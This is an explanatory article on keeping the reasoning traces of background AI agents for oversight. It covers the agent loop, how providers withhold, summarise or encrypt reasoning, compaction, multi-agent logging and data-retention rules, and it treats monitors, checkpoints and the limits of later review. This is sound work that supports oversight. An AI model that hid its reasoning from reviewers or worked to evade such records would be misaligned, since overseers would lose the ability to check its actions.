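# Keeping the reasoning traces of background AI agents for oversight, and what it costs in privacy

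## How a background agent differs from a chat assistant

A background agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task while the user who delegated it is away. Such agents sort mail, fill in forms, book travel and write code, working for anywhere from minutes to days. As they work, the models inside them usually write out what they have found and what to do next. This text, called a reasoning trace, can show a later reader why an agent sent one email and not another. It also records private information about the user and about people who have never heard of the agent. Whoever runs the system therefore has to decide whether to keep the traces, for how long, and who may read them.

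A session assistant, the more familiar product, is a chatbot that answers while the user is present and stops when the conversation stops. Like a background agent, it runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build an answer. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a context window of one million tokens, in beta, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in February 2026.

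On its own, a model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as "search mail" and a client's name. A program around the model recognises the format, runs the function and returns the result as more text. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness also determines which tools exist, which accounts they can access and which calls must wait for a person's permission.

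A classifier sorts an input into one of a few categories, which is a narrower job than a chatbot's. Anthropic runs one on the outgoing messages of its agent Claude Duet to catch sensitive information, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. Classifiers are often used as monitors, which are automated systems that read an agent's work and flag problems.

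### The agent loop

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed accountant has connected an agent to her mail and calendar. She has told it to check both every four hours, draft replies to clients and alert her to anything urgent. At four in the afternoon, a timer in the harness starts a run.

1. **Read.** The harness assembles a text from her standing instructions, notes from earlier runs, the list of available tools and the new messages. The model takes in all of it.
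2. **Reason.** The model writes a passage for itself: a client wants to move Thursday's meeting to the morning, so the calendar comes next.
3. **Act.** The model writes a tool call that asks for Thursday's appointments.
4. **Observe.** The harness runs the call and appends the result. Thursday morning is taken, by a meeting with a second client about his tax arrears.
5. **Repeat.** The model runs again on the longer text, and perhaps looks up Friday.

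Each step consists of reasoning, a tool call and its result. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of making another call, when it reaches a step limit, or when the harness halts it to ask the accountant a question. Shi and DiFranzo cite ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues published in 2022, as an early example of alternating between reasoning and external action.

In its simplest form the loop only ever adds text. If $C_t$ is the text in the context window at step $t$, and $r_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the reasoning, the tool call and the observed result, then

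$$C_{t+1} = C_t + r_t + a_t + o_t$$

where the plus sign means "append". The agent needed the second client's appointment only to see that the morning was taken. His arrears nonetheless stay in the text for the rest of the run and can turn up in any later passage of reasoning, including one about somebody else. When a text nears the limit of the window, the harness can shorten it: since November 2025 Anthropic has had its chat product summarise earlier messages at that point. From then on the model works from the summary.

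### Five differences

The most obvious difference is whether the user is present. A chat assistant does nothing further until the user types again. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes Cowork, an Anthropic product that works inside a folder the user opens to it. Cowork plans and carries out a task and reports its progress without waiting for a prompt at each step. Anthropic presented it as a move from conversation to delegation.

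A background agent can also work for a long time, because a single run is long or because the user's instruction stays in force across many short runs. Each check the agent does for the accountant might take two minutes, but her instruction to keep checking has no end date.

A background agent can also see more of a user's data. A chat assistant without connected apps sees only what the user chooses to type or upload, while an agent with access to her mailbox can search it on its own. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's Duet can connect to more than 6,000 outside apps, and the newspaper's article *OpenAI’s Dots explained* gives a figure of more than 4,000 for OpenAI's rival product, Dots. A typical user will presumably connect only a handful.

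Chat assistants and background agents differ less in memory than they used to. Anthropic extended memory from chat history to its free users in March 2026, so an ordinary chatbot may well have access to what its user said last month. But an agent depends on memory more, because a run that starts at eight in the evening needs a record of what the run at four already did, or the client gets two replies. Dots carries context across channels, so a user can begin a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack, the workplace messaging service.

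Finally, an agent takes actions, while a session assistant in its simplest form only answers. A wrong action takes effect without anyone having to rely on it first, as they must for a wrong answer to do harm. Shi and DiFranzo give the examples of a coding agent that edits files, a browser agent that submits forms and a service agent that changes a booking. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for its workspace agents, which companies set up for their teams and which it says "do more than answer a prompt". One that its own product team built answers employees' questions in Slack and files a ticket when it finds a new problem.

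A system is a background agent if it works through tools over several steps while the user is away. Background agents vary in how long they run, how much they can access and how much they remember, and these differences determine how much an agent can do and how much information it takes in.

### Borderline cases

ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product, looks like a chatbot but has a feature called Scheduled Tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, a task can run once, repeat on a schedule, start when an event occurs, or watch for changes, using connected apps and the browser. OpenAI says the feature keeps projects moving when the user is away from their computer and phone. At Anthropic, starting a conversation and handing over a task now look nearly the same. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* says that users do both from the same message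 box, and the company has been rolling out Cowork's functions to every conversation since September 2026.

The same product can work as both a session assistant and a background agent, so it makes more sense to classify each run than the product. It is a session assistant when a user asks a question and reads the answer right away. If she uses the same window to set up a job that opens her mail at six the next morning, that job is the work of a background agent. A scheduled message that opens no account and calls no tool is closer to a reminder than to a background agent.

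A coding agent left running overnight is an older case than the consumer agents. Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers* (2025) mentions a customer who had the model write code on its own for 30 hours. Such an agent counts as a background agent because it edits files and runs tests, and nobody watches for 30 hours. It may work in a single repository (a store of program code) and never open a mailbox. The programmer can compare the files before and after to see what changed, but not why. The agent needs as much oversight as any other background agent, but keeping its reasoning traces poses little privacy risk unless somebody has left customer data in the code.

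OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that does research unasked and delivers updates drawn from the user's chats and connected apps such as a calendar. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Daily Brief, which gathers urgent items from Gmail and upcoming calendar events into a morning digest. Neither feature sends anything to anyone else, so one could say that both only answer the user, though without waiting to be asked.

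A read-only agent also needs tool calls to read a mailbox, and the result of each call enters the text just as it would if the agent could reply. The agent cannot send a client's file to the wrong address, but it can still copy the file's contents into its reasoning. It therefore counts as a background agent that has fewer ways to do damage but takes in much the same data. Read-only access is also only a setting. Muse, Meta's agent, lets users choose whether it can only read their mail or also send on their behalf. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read until July 2026, when it gained tools to draft, send and organise mail, which administrators have to switch on.

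### What the consumer agents of 2026 do while the user is away

Four large companies brought agents of this kind to individual customers in 2026. Google announced Gemini Spark in time for its I/O developer conference, and Meta published *Introducing Muse* (2026) in September. OpenAI presented Dots on 29 September. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, with a waitlist for paying subscribers in the United States. All four agents run in the cloud, so they keep working when the user's laptop is shut.

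Duet and Dots differ in what they do without a new request. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes Anthropic as saying that Duet looks through the connected accounts "every few hours". Anthropic's reason is that constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Duet sends a morning briefing and otherwise contacts the user only when something needs approval or attention. When Dots have no task, they carry on with what OpenAI calls proactive research in the connected apps. In that mode they have read-only access, so they cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. When given a task, they handle work such as restaurant bookings and invoicing.

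Spark depends more on standing instructions than Muse does. Google suggests, for example, having it check each month's credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees and watch the inbox for news from a child's school. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), written for the Australian launch, a small business owner has it scan for customer inquiries and draft replies for review. Muse takes on longer goals, such as getting a better price for a car or lowering a bill. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it reports back when something changes or it needs approval. Meta also has it make suggestions unprompted. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and remind the user of her friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out.

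The makers limit what these agents can do. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel allows it. Duet asks before it sends potentially sensitive messages, pays for something or deletes information, and its request shows the proposed action, the destination and the content. Some acts, such as trading securities, are off limits even if the user agrees. OpenAI stresses that Dots users can step in at any time.

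Google promises more loosely that Spark is designed to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". In the same announcement, Google suggests having Spark send a daily digest of school deadlines to the user and her partner. That is hard to reconcile with asking before every email, unless one approval covers the whole series.

These descriptions all come from the companies that built the agents, and they do not show how reliably the agents behave as described. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

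### Why checking moves to afterwards, and why the record grows

Someone using a chat assistant routinely checks its work because she sees each answer before she uses it. A background agent works while the user is away, so something else has to do the checking. The agent could ask permission at every step, but the user would then have to stay at her desk, and her attention would soon fade. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", since people who receive too many requests learn to approve them without checking. Shi and DiFranzo agree, and would place checkpoints before acts that are consequential and hard to reverse, at points of high uncertainty, and where the act affects people other than the user. Most steps would then proceed without human review.

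Approval requests cover only the actions an agent proposes, so they miss cases where it wrongly does nothing. This matters for an agent whose main skill is supposed to be judgment. Suppose a client writes on Monday that the tax office has brought a deadline forward, and the accountant's agent files the message as routine. The accountant receives no approval request and finds out only after the deadline has passed. To learn how the agent interpreted the message, she needs a record of that run.

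Shi and DiFranzo call the general pattern the reduced-supervision paradox: an agent is more valuable when it needs less supervision, but less supervision makes the systems that limit and record its actions more important. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, to see how much outsiders can learn about these systems. Tool access was clearly visible in 40 documents and monitoring traces in 37. Checkpoint placement was clear in only 6, the independence of the result's validator in 4, error recovery in 2, and a way for people to contest an action in 1. They chose documents rich in technical detail and counted only public information, so the figures don't measure how many controls companies use without describing them.

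Their reading of the imbalance is also an objection to relying on records. A full log of a payment to the wrong person does not bring the money back, and a company can point to its logs while leaving the user to discover and repair the damage. Later review cannot replace a checkpoint before an irreversible act, but it covers the steps that are too numerous or too ordinary to interrupt anybody for, and it can show where the next checkpoint should go. A short summary from the agent is not enough for this review, because it can hide where the decisive action occurred and because the system that acted also wrote it.

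The same features that make it necessary to review a background agent's work also create more material to review. Longer delegations produce more steps. Each connected account brings in more people, and memory carries what the agent learned about them from one run into the next. Above all, an agent reads far more than it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes an agent for Slack that looks at all the messages in a channel to judge whether it has something useful to add, and stays silent on most messages in most channels. A log of what it read to make those decisions could include the whole channel, even though a log of its own messages would be short.

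For the accountant, a check every four hours comes to 180 checks in 30 days. Assuming each check takes 20 steps, that makes 3,600 recorded steps. The total would be 900 at 5 steps a check and 9,000 at 50. Assuming 1,000 tokens a step, 3,600 steps add up to 3.6 million tokens, more than three times what a one-million-token context window holds. No single run could fit the whole month's record in its window, so the agent must rely on stored notes for any continuity.

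Many of those steps concern her clients. People write to an accountant about unpaid tax, a divorce that splits a business, or an illness that made them miss a filing date. If she asked a chat assistant for help, she could leave out the names. The background agent opens her messages six times a day and reads them with the names included, although the clients addressed them to her.

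## What a reasoning trace records, and what it does not

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself as it works. Each of the accountant's six daily checks can leave a trace along with several other records, and the names for these records overlap. Shi and DiFranzo, for instance, use "trace" for the evidence of what an agent did, which is closer to an action log.

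### One step in six records

In the accountant's case, the agent has just found that a meeting with the second client fills Thursday morning. In its next step, it looks up Friday. The table shows an invented version of that step as it would appear in each record.

| Record | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "The tax arrears meeting fills Thursday morning. It sounds urgent, so don't offer to move it. Try Friday." | Whether the search ran and what it found |
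| Action log | 16:02:11, calendar search, Friday 8:00 to 12:00. Result: no appointments. | Why the agent left Thursday alone |
| Transcript | The standing instructions, the new mail and all earlier steps, then the reasoning, search and result above | Whatever the harness failed to record |
| Final report | "A client asked to move Thursday's meeting. I drafted a reply offering Friday at ten." | The arrears meeting and the option of moving it |
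| Agent memory | "Offered Friday at ten, waiting for an answer." | How the agent arrived at the offer |
| Activations | Long lists of numbers for every token | Anything a person could read directly |

The action log would contain the same line if the agent had mistaken Thursday for a public holiday. A reviewer can tell a sensible choice from a lucky one only by reading the reasoning. But "Try Friday" is only a plan, and it could have failed because the calendar service was down. A reviewer therefore needs the reasoning and the log together, in order, as they appear in a transcript.

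An agent's memory is a poor record of the past because the agent keeps it for future use. For example, when a client accepts a new appointment, the agent replaces the note "waiting for an answer" with the appointment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends documenting what an agent reads from memory and writes to it, so that investigators can tell whether an attacker has tampered with the memory. The paper's proposals for reporting security incidents draw on input from 23 experts.

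Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from its input to the next token. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer produces 640,000 of them for each token. The trace contains only the resulting tokens, so even a complete trace may not match the computation behind an action. Anyone with the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the exact text can recompute the activations, at least approximately, but the accountant does not have the weights of a model that runs on a provider's computers.

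Models also write progress updates for the person watching, and these can look like reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, several recent Claude models can write one before a tool call, describing what they found and what they will do next. OpenAI similarly has developers label a model's intermediate messages as commentary, to distinguish them from the final answer. Progress updates are a poor substitute for a trace because Claude can skip them, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, which are common in background work.

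### Raw, summarised, withheld and encrypted reasoning

Most developers use a model through an API, which lets their program send text to the provider's computers and receive text back. The provider decides in what form to send them the model's reasoning.

Raw reasoning is the full text as the model wrote it. Developers can read it when they run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw text from the company's open-weight models, and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

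No setting in Anthropic's API now returns the raw reasoning text. Developers can request a summary, but a different model writes it, and the reasoning model never receives it. OpenAI also offers summaries on request, though it may require an organisation to verify itself first.

The provider can also withhold the text altogether. This is the default on recent Claude models, where the API returns a thinking block, its container for reasoning, with an empty text field. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. It may also redact parts of the reasoning for safety, and those blocks have no readable text under any setting. A developer can't reliably get around this by asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic warns that on several models such a request may be refused under the category "reasoning extraction".

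Withheld reasoning still has to get back to the model. In the loop described earlier, the model needs the reasoning from one step when it takes the next, and the provider may not have stored it. Encryption solves this:

1. The model reasons and writes a tool call. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a key it keeps and sends the encrypted text along with the call.
2. The harness runs the call and sends back the result, together with the encrypted text, unchanged.
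3. The provider decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into the context window, and the model continues.

Anthropic puts the encrypted text in a field named "signature", which its API also uses to check that Claude produced the block. OpenAI returns its equivalent, encrypted reasoning items, by default when a developer has switched storage off or has zero data retention. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing, with listed exceptions. Google's equivalent for its Gemini models is the thought signature.

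A customer can therefore have an agent's full reasoning on her own disk and be unable to read it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent for its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

Storing the encrypted text for a later investigation does not help much either. Each provider limits where it will accept the text back. Blocks from four of Anthropic's newest models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. OpenAI drops reasoning items when a developer changes model family, moves to a less capable model or switches organisation. An outside auditor who received the accountant's files could not simply send them to the provider and have the model continue. Even if he could, the API would return the model's next output, not the old reasoning.

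These checks also interfere with a common privacy measure, replacing names with codes. Suppose the accountant's harness replaces the second client's name with a code after the calendar search. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI's API removes any reasoning that came after the edited tool result. Anthropic's newer models run a similar check on the earlier text, and a request that fails it can produce an error. The harness can avoid these problems by redacting only an archived copy, or by substituting the code before the model first sees the name.

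Customers do learn how much the model reasoned, because they pay for it. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If the log includes this number, a reviewer can use it to find unusual steps. If most calendar searches took 200 tokens of reasoning and one took 9,000, something about that one was difficult, though the reviewer can't tell what from the number alone.

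The providers explain only briefly why they withhold full traces. Anthropic says summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", but doesn't name the misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for its older models o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason. In its current guide, OpenAI describes removing reasoning items as one of its safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. A full trace would presumably teach a competitor's model more than an answer alone.

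A provider therefore has both a commercial and a safety reason to hide traces. Neither company cites the privacy of people mentioned in the reasoning in these documents. Hiding the traces keeps the raw text from the customer, but the provider can still process it because it needs the text to run the model. A person who delegates work to a hosted agent usually has the action log and at best a summary of the reasoning.

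### What compaction removes

Even a harness that receives readable reasoning can lose it to compaction, which replaces older text with a summary during a long run. Sample code from OpenAI sets the threshold at 200,000 tokens, which an agent would reach after 200 steps at the 1,000 tokens per step assumed earlier. The accountant's checks take 20 steps each and stay well below the threshold, but a coding agent that works through the night could pass it several times.

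Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a process in which Claude writes the summary on the server. According to Anthropic's step-by-step instructions, the API puts the summary in a compaction block and drops everything before that block on later requests. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another option, in which developers set rules for the API to clear old tool results or old reasoning without replacing them with a summary.

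OpenAI's summary is itself encrypted, and the company calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI documentation quoted on its developer forum in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps the user's messages word for word but puts the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning into a single encrypted item. An example in OpenAI's reference pages shows a readable request for a web page for a dog petting café, followed by a string of encrypted characters in place of a readable record of what the agent did.

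In the notation used earlier, the text $C_k$ at step $k$ gives way to a shorter one,

$$C'_k = u_k + s_k$$

where $u_k$ is whatever the API keeps word for word and $s_k$ is the summary. The next passage of reasoning, the next call and its result then follow $C'_k$ instead of $C_k$.

A summary that helps an agent resume its work can still be a bad record of its reasoning. Anthropic once supplied developers with a default prompt for such summaries, now deprecated, which called for next steps, open questions, the user's preferences and any promises made to the user, written so that work could resume immediately. An agent that has settled on Friday can continue without its reasons for ruling out Thursday, so a summary that follows the prompt could well omit them.

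Compaction shortens only the text the model works from, and developers can choose to have the harness save the full version elsewhere first. OpenAI suggests dropping the items before the latest compaction item to keep requests small and fast. If the request history is the only log, dropping those items would delete the readable record of the earlier work.

A reviewer needs the summary as well as the full transcript. Suppose that early in a long run an agent reads a client's letter about a tax deadline moved forward to Friday, and the summary mentions only "a letter about a deadline". Two hundred steps later, the agent puts the letter at the bottom of the list. From the full transcript alone, the agent would seem to have ignored a date it could still see. With the summary, the reviewer can see that compaction had removed the date before the agent made the decision, and that this caused the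 error. If the summary is encrypted, the reviewer can't tell which explanation is right.

### When several agents share one decision

Larger tasks often go to several agents at once. A lead agent hands parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own context window and trace. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites specialisation, computing efficiency and the limited size of context windows as reasons to work this way.

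The accountant's provider might split her agent in two, so that a mail agent reads her messages and passes a list to a lead agent, which decides what to tell her. Suppose the mail agent reads the letter about the earlier tax deadline, reasons that tax offices send many letters, and lists it as "routine correspondence". The lead agent sees nothing urgent on the list and stays silent. Its trace is sensible given the list. The mail agent's trace contains the mistake but not the decision to stay silent. To find out why she heard nothing, the accountant would need both traces and the list that the mail agent passed on.

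Luo and Leon-Garcia model a multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, data sources and points of human approval. In their design, the behaviour to govern includes the final output, the delegations between agents and any changes to the graph during the run. A layer outside the agents, called the agent mesh, handles the interactions that matter for policy and produces the audit events, so the record of who asked whom for what doesn't depend on an agent mentioning it. They built a prototype of only some of the mechanisms, and the complete design remains a proposal.

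Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that investigators collect the messages between agents, the intermediate states of sub-agents, and the delegations and trust boundaries, since a breach may have begun several agents away from the visible damage. They add that agents running in parallel share the problems of other distributed systems, including delays and clocks that disagree. If the lead agent's clock is three seconds slow, the logs can make it look as if the lead agent read the list before the mail agent sent it.

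Timestamps alone are therefore not enough to reassemble the traces. Each run needs an identifier, and each sub-agent's record needs the identifier of the run and step that started it. Each message needs a number that appears in both the sender's and recipient's records. The harness should also record which permissions the lead agent passed on. With these links, a reviewer can follow the letter from the mailbox to the lead agent's silence, even if the timestamps are wrong.

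The forms of release described above make this harder. If the two agents run on models from different providers, each provider can decrypt only its own model's reasoning. The messages between the agents may then be the only readable link between the two traces, provided the harness records them.

### What an accountable record needs

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how law, politics and other fields use the word "accountability", and cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The paper adopts a common core in which one party answers to another that has a legitimate claim on its work. The process has three phases: the first party gives an account, the second questions it, and the second then judges and may impose a sanction. A record supplies material for the first two phases, but keeping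 more text doesn't make anybody accountable. Whoever may have to give an account must decide beforehand what information to preserve.

Cranefield and Oren also repeat an old distinction between financial accounts, which contain detailed information in a standard format, and narrative accounts, which explain or justify conduct. An action log resembles a financial account, and an agent's final report resembles a narrative one. A raw trace fits neither category very well, because the model wrote it before acting and for its own use. The trace therefore has some evidential value that a justification written afterwards lacks.

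Shi and DiFranzo examine the record in terms of delegated power. They follow a single act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation, in which an affected person can challenge the act. Their work and the lists of Pustozerova and colleagues together suggest that a reviewer must be able to establish the state of the world when the agent made a decision, the options it considered, the authority it relied on and the result.

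A reasoning trace records only the parts of the state of the world that the model wrote down, such as the arrears meeting but not the rest of Thursday's calendar. The action log contains the search result returned at 16:02, which matters because the calendar may have changed by evening. Neither record includes the model version or the contents of the agent's memory at the time, unless the harness saves those too.

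The trace is most useful for showing which options the agent considered. An action log contains only the calls the agent made, so it omits the idea of moving the arrears meeting, which the agent rejected. It also omits decisions to do nothing. The log shows that the mail agent opened the letter about the tax deadline, but not how the agent understood it. However, the trace includes only options that the model put into words, and a provider's summary may leave out some of those.

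A reasoning trace is weak evidence of what the agent was authorized to do. The model might write that the accountant lets it draft replies, but that is only its reading of her instructions. Her actual permissions are in the harness, in the permission settings and the approvals she has given. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a record of tool calls may lack the version of the policy that allowed them. If the accountant widened the agent's permissions on Tuesday, a reviewer can't tell from Wednesday's settings whether Monday's email was allowed.

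The result of an action comes after the reasoning that led to it. The agent can predict in its reasoning that a reply will go out, and the log can show that the mail service accepted it, but neither shows whether the client read it or turned up on Friday. Shi and DiFranzo want the result checked using evidence sufficiently independent of the agent that acted, which rules out relying on the agent's next passage of reasoning.

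A record with all four elements would be long and contain a lot of private information about other people, and few readers need all of it. Shi and DiFranzo would give different readers different views of it, linked by a shared identifier for the action. Developers need the detailed steps, and auditors need the permissions and policy versions. Users need a clear account of the important actions and of what they can still change. Third parties may only need to know which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected. The second client would learn nothing from this view, because the agent took no action that involved him, even though the reasoning trace mentions his tax arrears.

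## What it means to keep or delete a trace

Retention means storing a record after the task that produced it has ended. Companies tend to describe it as a number of days, but understanding a retention policy also requires knowing what the company stores, who holds the record, who may read it, and for what purpose.

Three records that are kept for 30 days by default differ in who holds them, what they contain, who can read them and what they are for. OpenAI keeps API abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each session on the programmer's own computer for 30 days so that she can resume it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the sessions are saved in plaintext, so anybody who can open her files can read them. Grafana Labs' *Data handling and privacy*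 describes a monitoring service for companies that deploy agents. For 30 days, the service stores the prompts, tool calls and tool results that a company sends it, which the company can use to find faults and score its agent's work.

Suppose the accountant's agent files the letter about the tax deadline as routine, and the company that built the agent wants to know why. If the company uses Grafana Labs' service, it can look there. OpenAI may keep a log of the same request for just as long, but it does so for its own enforcement work.

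How long a trace is kept also depends on when the retention period starts. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* For chats on its Enterprise plan, the period starts at the latest activity in the conversation, according to *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. If an agent ran every four hours in one continuing session, a period counted this second way would restart six times a day, and the reasoning from the agent's first day would not expire while the session continued.

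Deleting traces after a fixed period keeps the store from growing indefinitely. For the accountant's agent, keeping traces for 30 days would mean storing the 3.6 million tokens estimated earlier, while a year without deletion would leave about 44 million.

### Safety logs, application state, caches, memory and training data

A provider can store the same step of an agent's work in several places. OpenAI, for example, keeps a safety log, called the abuse monitoring log, to detect misuse. It also keeps application state, which is data that a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation that the next request continues. OpenAI's main interface for developers saves each response as application state for at least 30 days unless the developer switches storage off. This copy is separate from the one in the safety log.

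The provider caches some of the numbers the model computes so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step of the agent loop. OpenAI may hold these numbers in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Agent memory usually lasts until somebody deletes it.

A company can also use the same session as training data, to adjust a model's weights. Anthropic keeps a consumer's Claude Code sessions for 30 days, or for five years if she allows training on them. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. On some plans for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the default is the reverse. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* warns staff that GitHub may train on their interactions unless they opt out. GitHub's list of this data includes comments, file names and repository structure.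 Deleting the stored session later does not undo the training.

OpenAI's table of retention periods, as it stood in autumn 2026, separates the safety log from application state. These are the rows that matter most for background agents:

| What the developer uses | Safety log | Application state | Eligible for zero data retention (ZDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days by default, none with storage off | Yes |
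| Response in background mode | Up to 30 days | Roughly 10 minutes for collection, longer with storage on | Yes, apart from those minutes |
| Conversation object | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Agent object | Up to 30 days | Until deleted | No |

OpenAI's description of the safety log mentions prompts, responses and classifier outputs, but not the raw reasoning that the company withholds from customers. A customer therefore can't tell from the table whether OpenAI keeps her agent's full trace or only its visible output for 30 days.

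### Zero data retention and persistent agents

Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists thinking as a feature that zero data retention (ZDR) covers, so the contractual promise not to store prompts and responses also applies to reasoning traces.

Customers have to ask for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI approves each customer individually, and Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation. Anthropic's consumer plans do not qualify, so the accountant could not get ZDR with an ordinary subscription.

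The ordinary exceptions are broad. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and if its safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also excludes its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention unless it authorises otherwise. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review. Neither company's promise covers the outside services that an agent calls.

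A persistent agent needs the storage that ZDR rules out. The model needs the whole text $C_t$ to take step $t$. With a plain API call, the customer's harness holds $C_t$ between steps and sends it again each time, so the provider can delete it after every reply. This works as long as the customer's harness keeps running. If the provider hosts the harness so that the agent can keep working after the customer's laptop is closed, the provider has to hold $C_t$ between steps. It also has to save something from the four o'clock run for the eight o'clock run.

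OpenAI's background mode has the same problem on a smaller scale. A customer's program starts a long request, disconnects, and checks from time to time whether the answer is ready (polling). OpenAI stores the finished answer on disk for roughly 10 minutes so that the program can retrieve it.

Anthropic excludes some features from zero data retention (ZDR), explaining that most of them store jobs, files or the state of a running program. With Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts the harness, transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. The exception is a self-hosted version, in which the transcripts still exist under ZDR but the customer stores them instead of Anthropic.

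Anthropic seems to base eligibility for zero data retention (ZDR) more on what a store contains than on how long it keeps the data. Its message threads keep an encrypted conversation in memory for no more than an hour after the last use, and they are ineligible. Its prompt cache, which is eligible, also sits in memory for a limited time but holds numbers computed from the conversation.

A customer can also lose ZDR coverage for some data without noticing. If a developer adds Anthropic's hosted code execution to an agent, the API accepts the request, and Anthropic may keep the data in that environment for up to 30 days. Anthropic regards this as the customer's choice. For Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic's servers instead block features that need to store prompts or responses, according to its *Zero data retention*.

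### Where the copies are

Suppose a small software company built the accountant's agent on OpenAI's API with storage switched on, and sends full records to Grafana Labs. At 16:02 the agent searches the accountant's calendar for Friday. Traces of that step may exist in six places.

| Place | What it may hold | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety log, stored response, cache | Up to 30 days for the log, at least 30 days for the response, up to 24 hours for the cache |
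| The software company | Transcript and agent memory | The company decides |
| Grafana Labs | Prompts, tool call and result | 30 days |
| Mail and calendar services | The original letters and appointments, perhaps a log of the agent's access | Each service decides |
| Backups | Earlier copies of any of these | Often unspecified |
| The accountant's device | Whatever the agent's app saves there | Depends on the app |

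Companies that use coding agents can deliberately make additional copies of a trace. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a feed that lets large customers collect their programmers' prompts and the agent's responses and tool calls. Anthropic offers a similar export and notes that the receiving service's retention and access rules apply after delivery. If either provider deletes its own copy, the customer's copy remains.

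The private information lasts as long as the longest-lived copy, whereas a reviewer can use only copies that she can open and read. If copy $i$ disappears on day $t_i$, and $R$ is the set of copies a given reviewer can read, then

$$T_{\text{exposure}} = \max_i t_i, \qquad T_{\text{review}} = \max_{i \in R} t_i \le T_{\text{exposure}}$$

For example, the software company might delete its transcripts after 14 days and ask Grafana Labs for its minimum retention period, also 14 days. The company's engineers could then investigate until day 14, while OpenAI could hold the record of the client's tax arrears until day 30 or later. A longer retention period for a copy the engineers can't read adds exposure without giving them more time to investigate.

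### What the guidance recommends logging

Monitoring systems often receive less than a full transcript. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for the data that programs emit about their own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that model messages are likely to contain personal data, and it makes recording search text and the documents found opt-in. OpenTelemetry's Python library does not capture content by default. Grafana Labs' connections to coding agents also capture only the model, the number of tokens, tool names and timing by default.

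A record of this kind would show that the accountant's agent searched the calendar at 16:02, how long the search took and how many tokens the model used. It would leave out the appointment and the reason for not moving it. The default protects her clients' privacy but gives a reviewer very little information.

Leaving out the user's prompt is not enough to protect privacy, because tool results can also contain private facts. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, log export is off by default, and prompts stay redacted even after a user turns it on. But the events Codex can export include a snippet of each tool's output, which could contain a customer's name.

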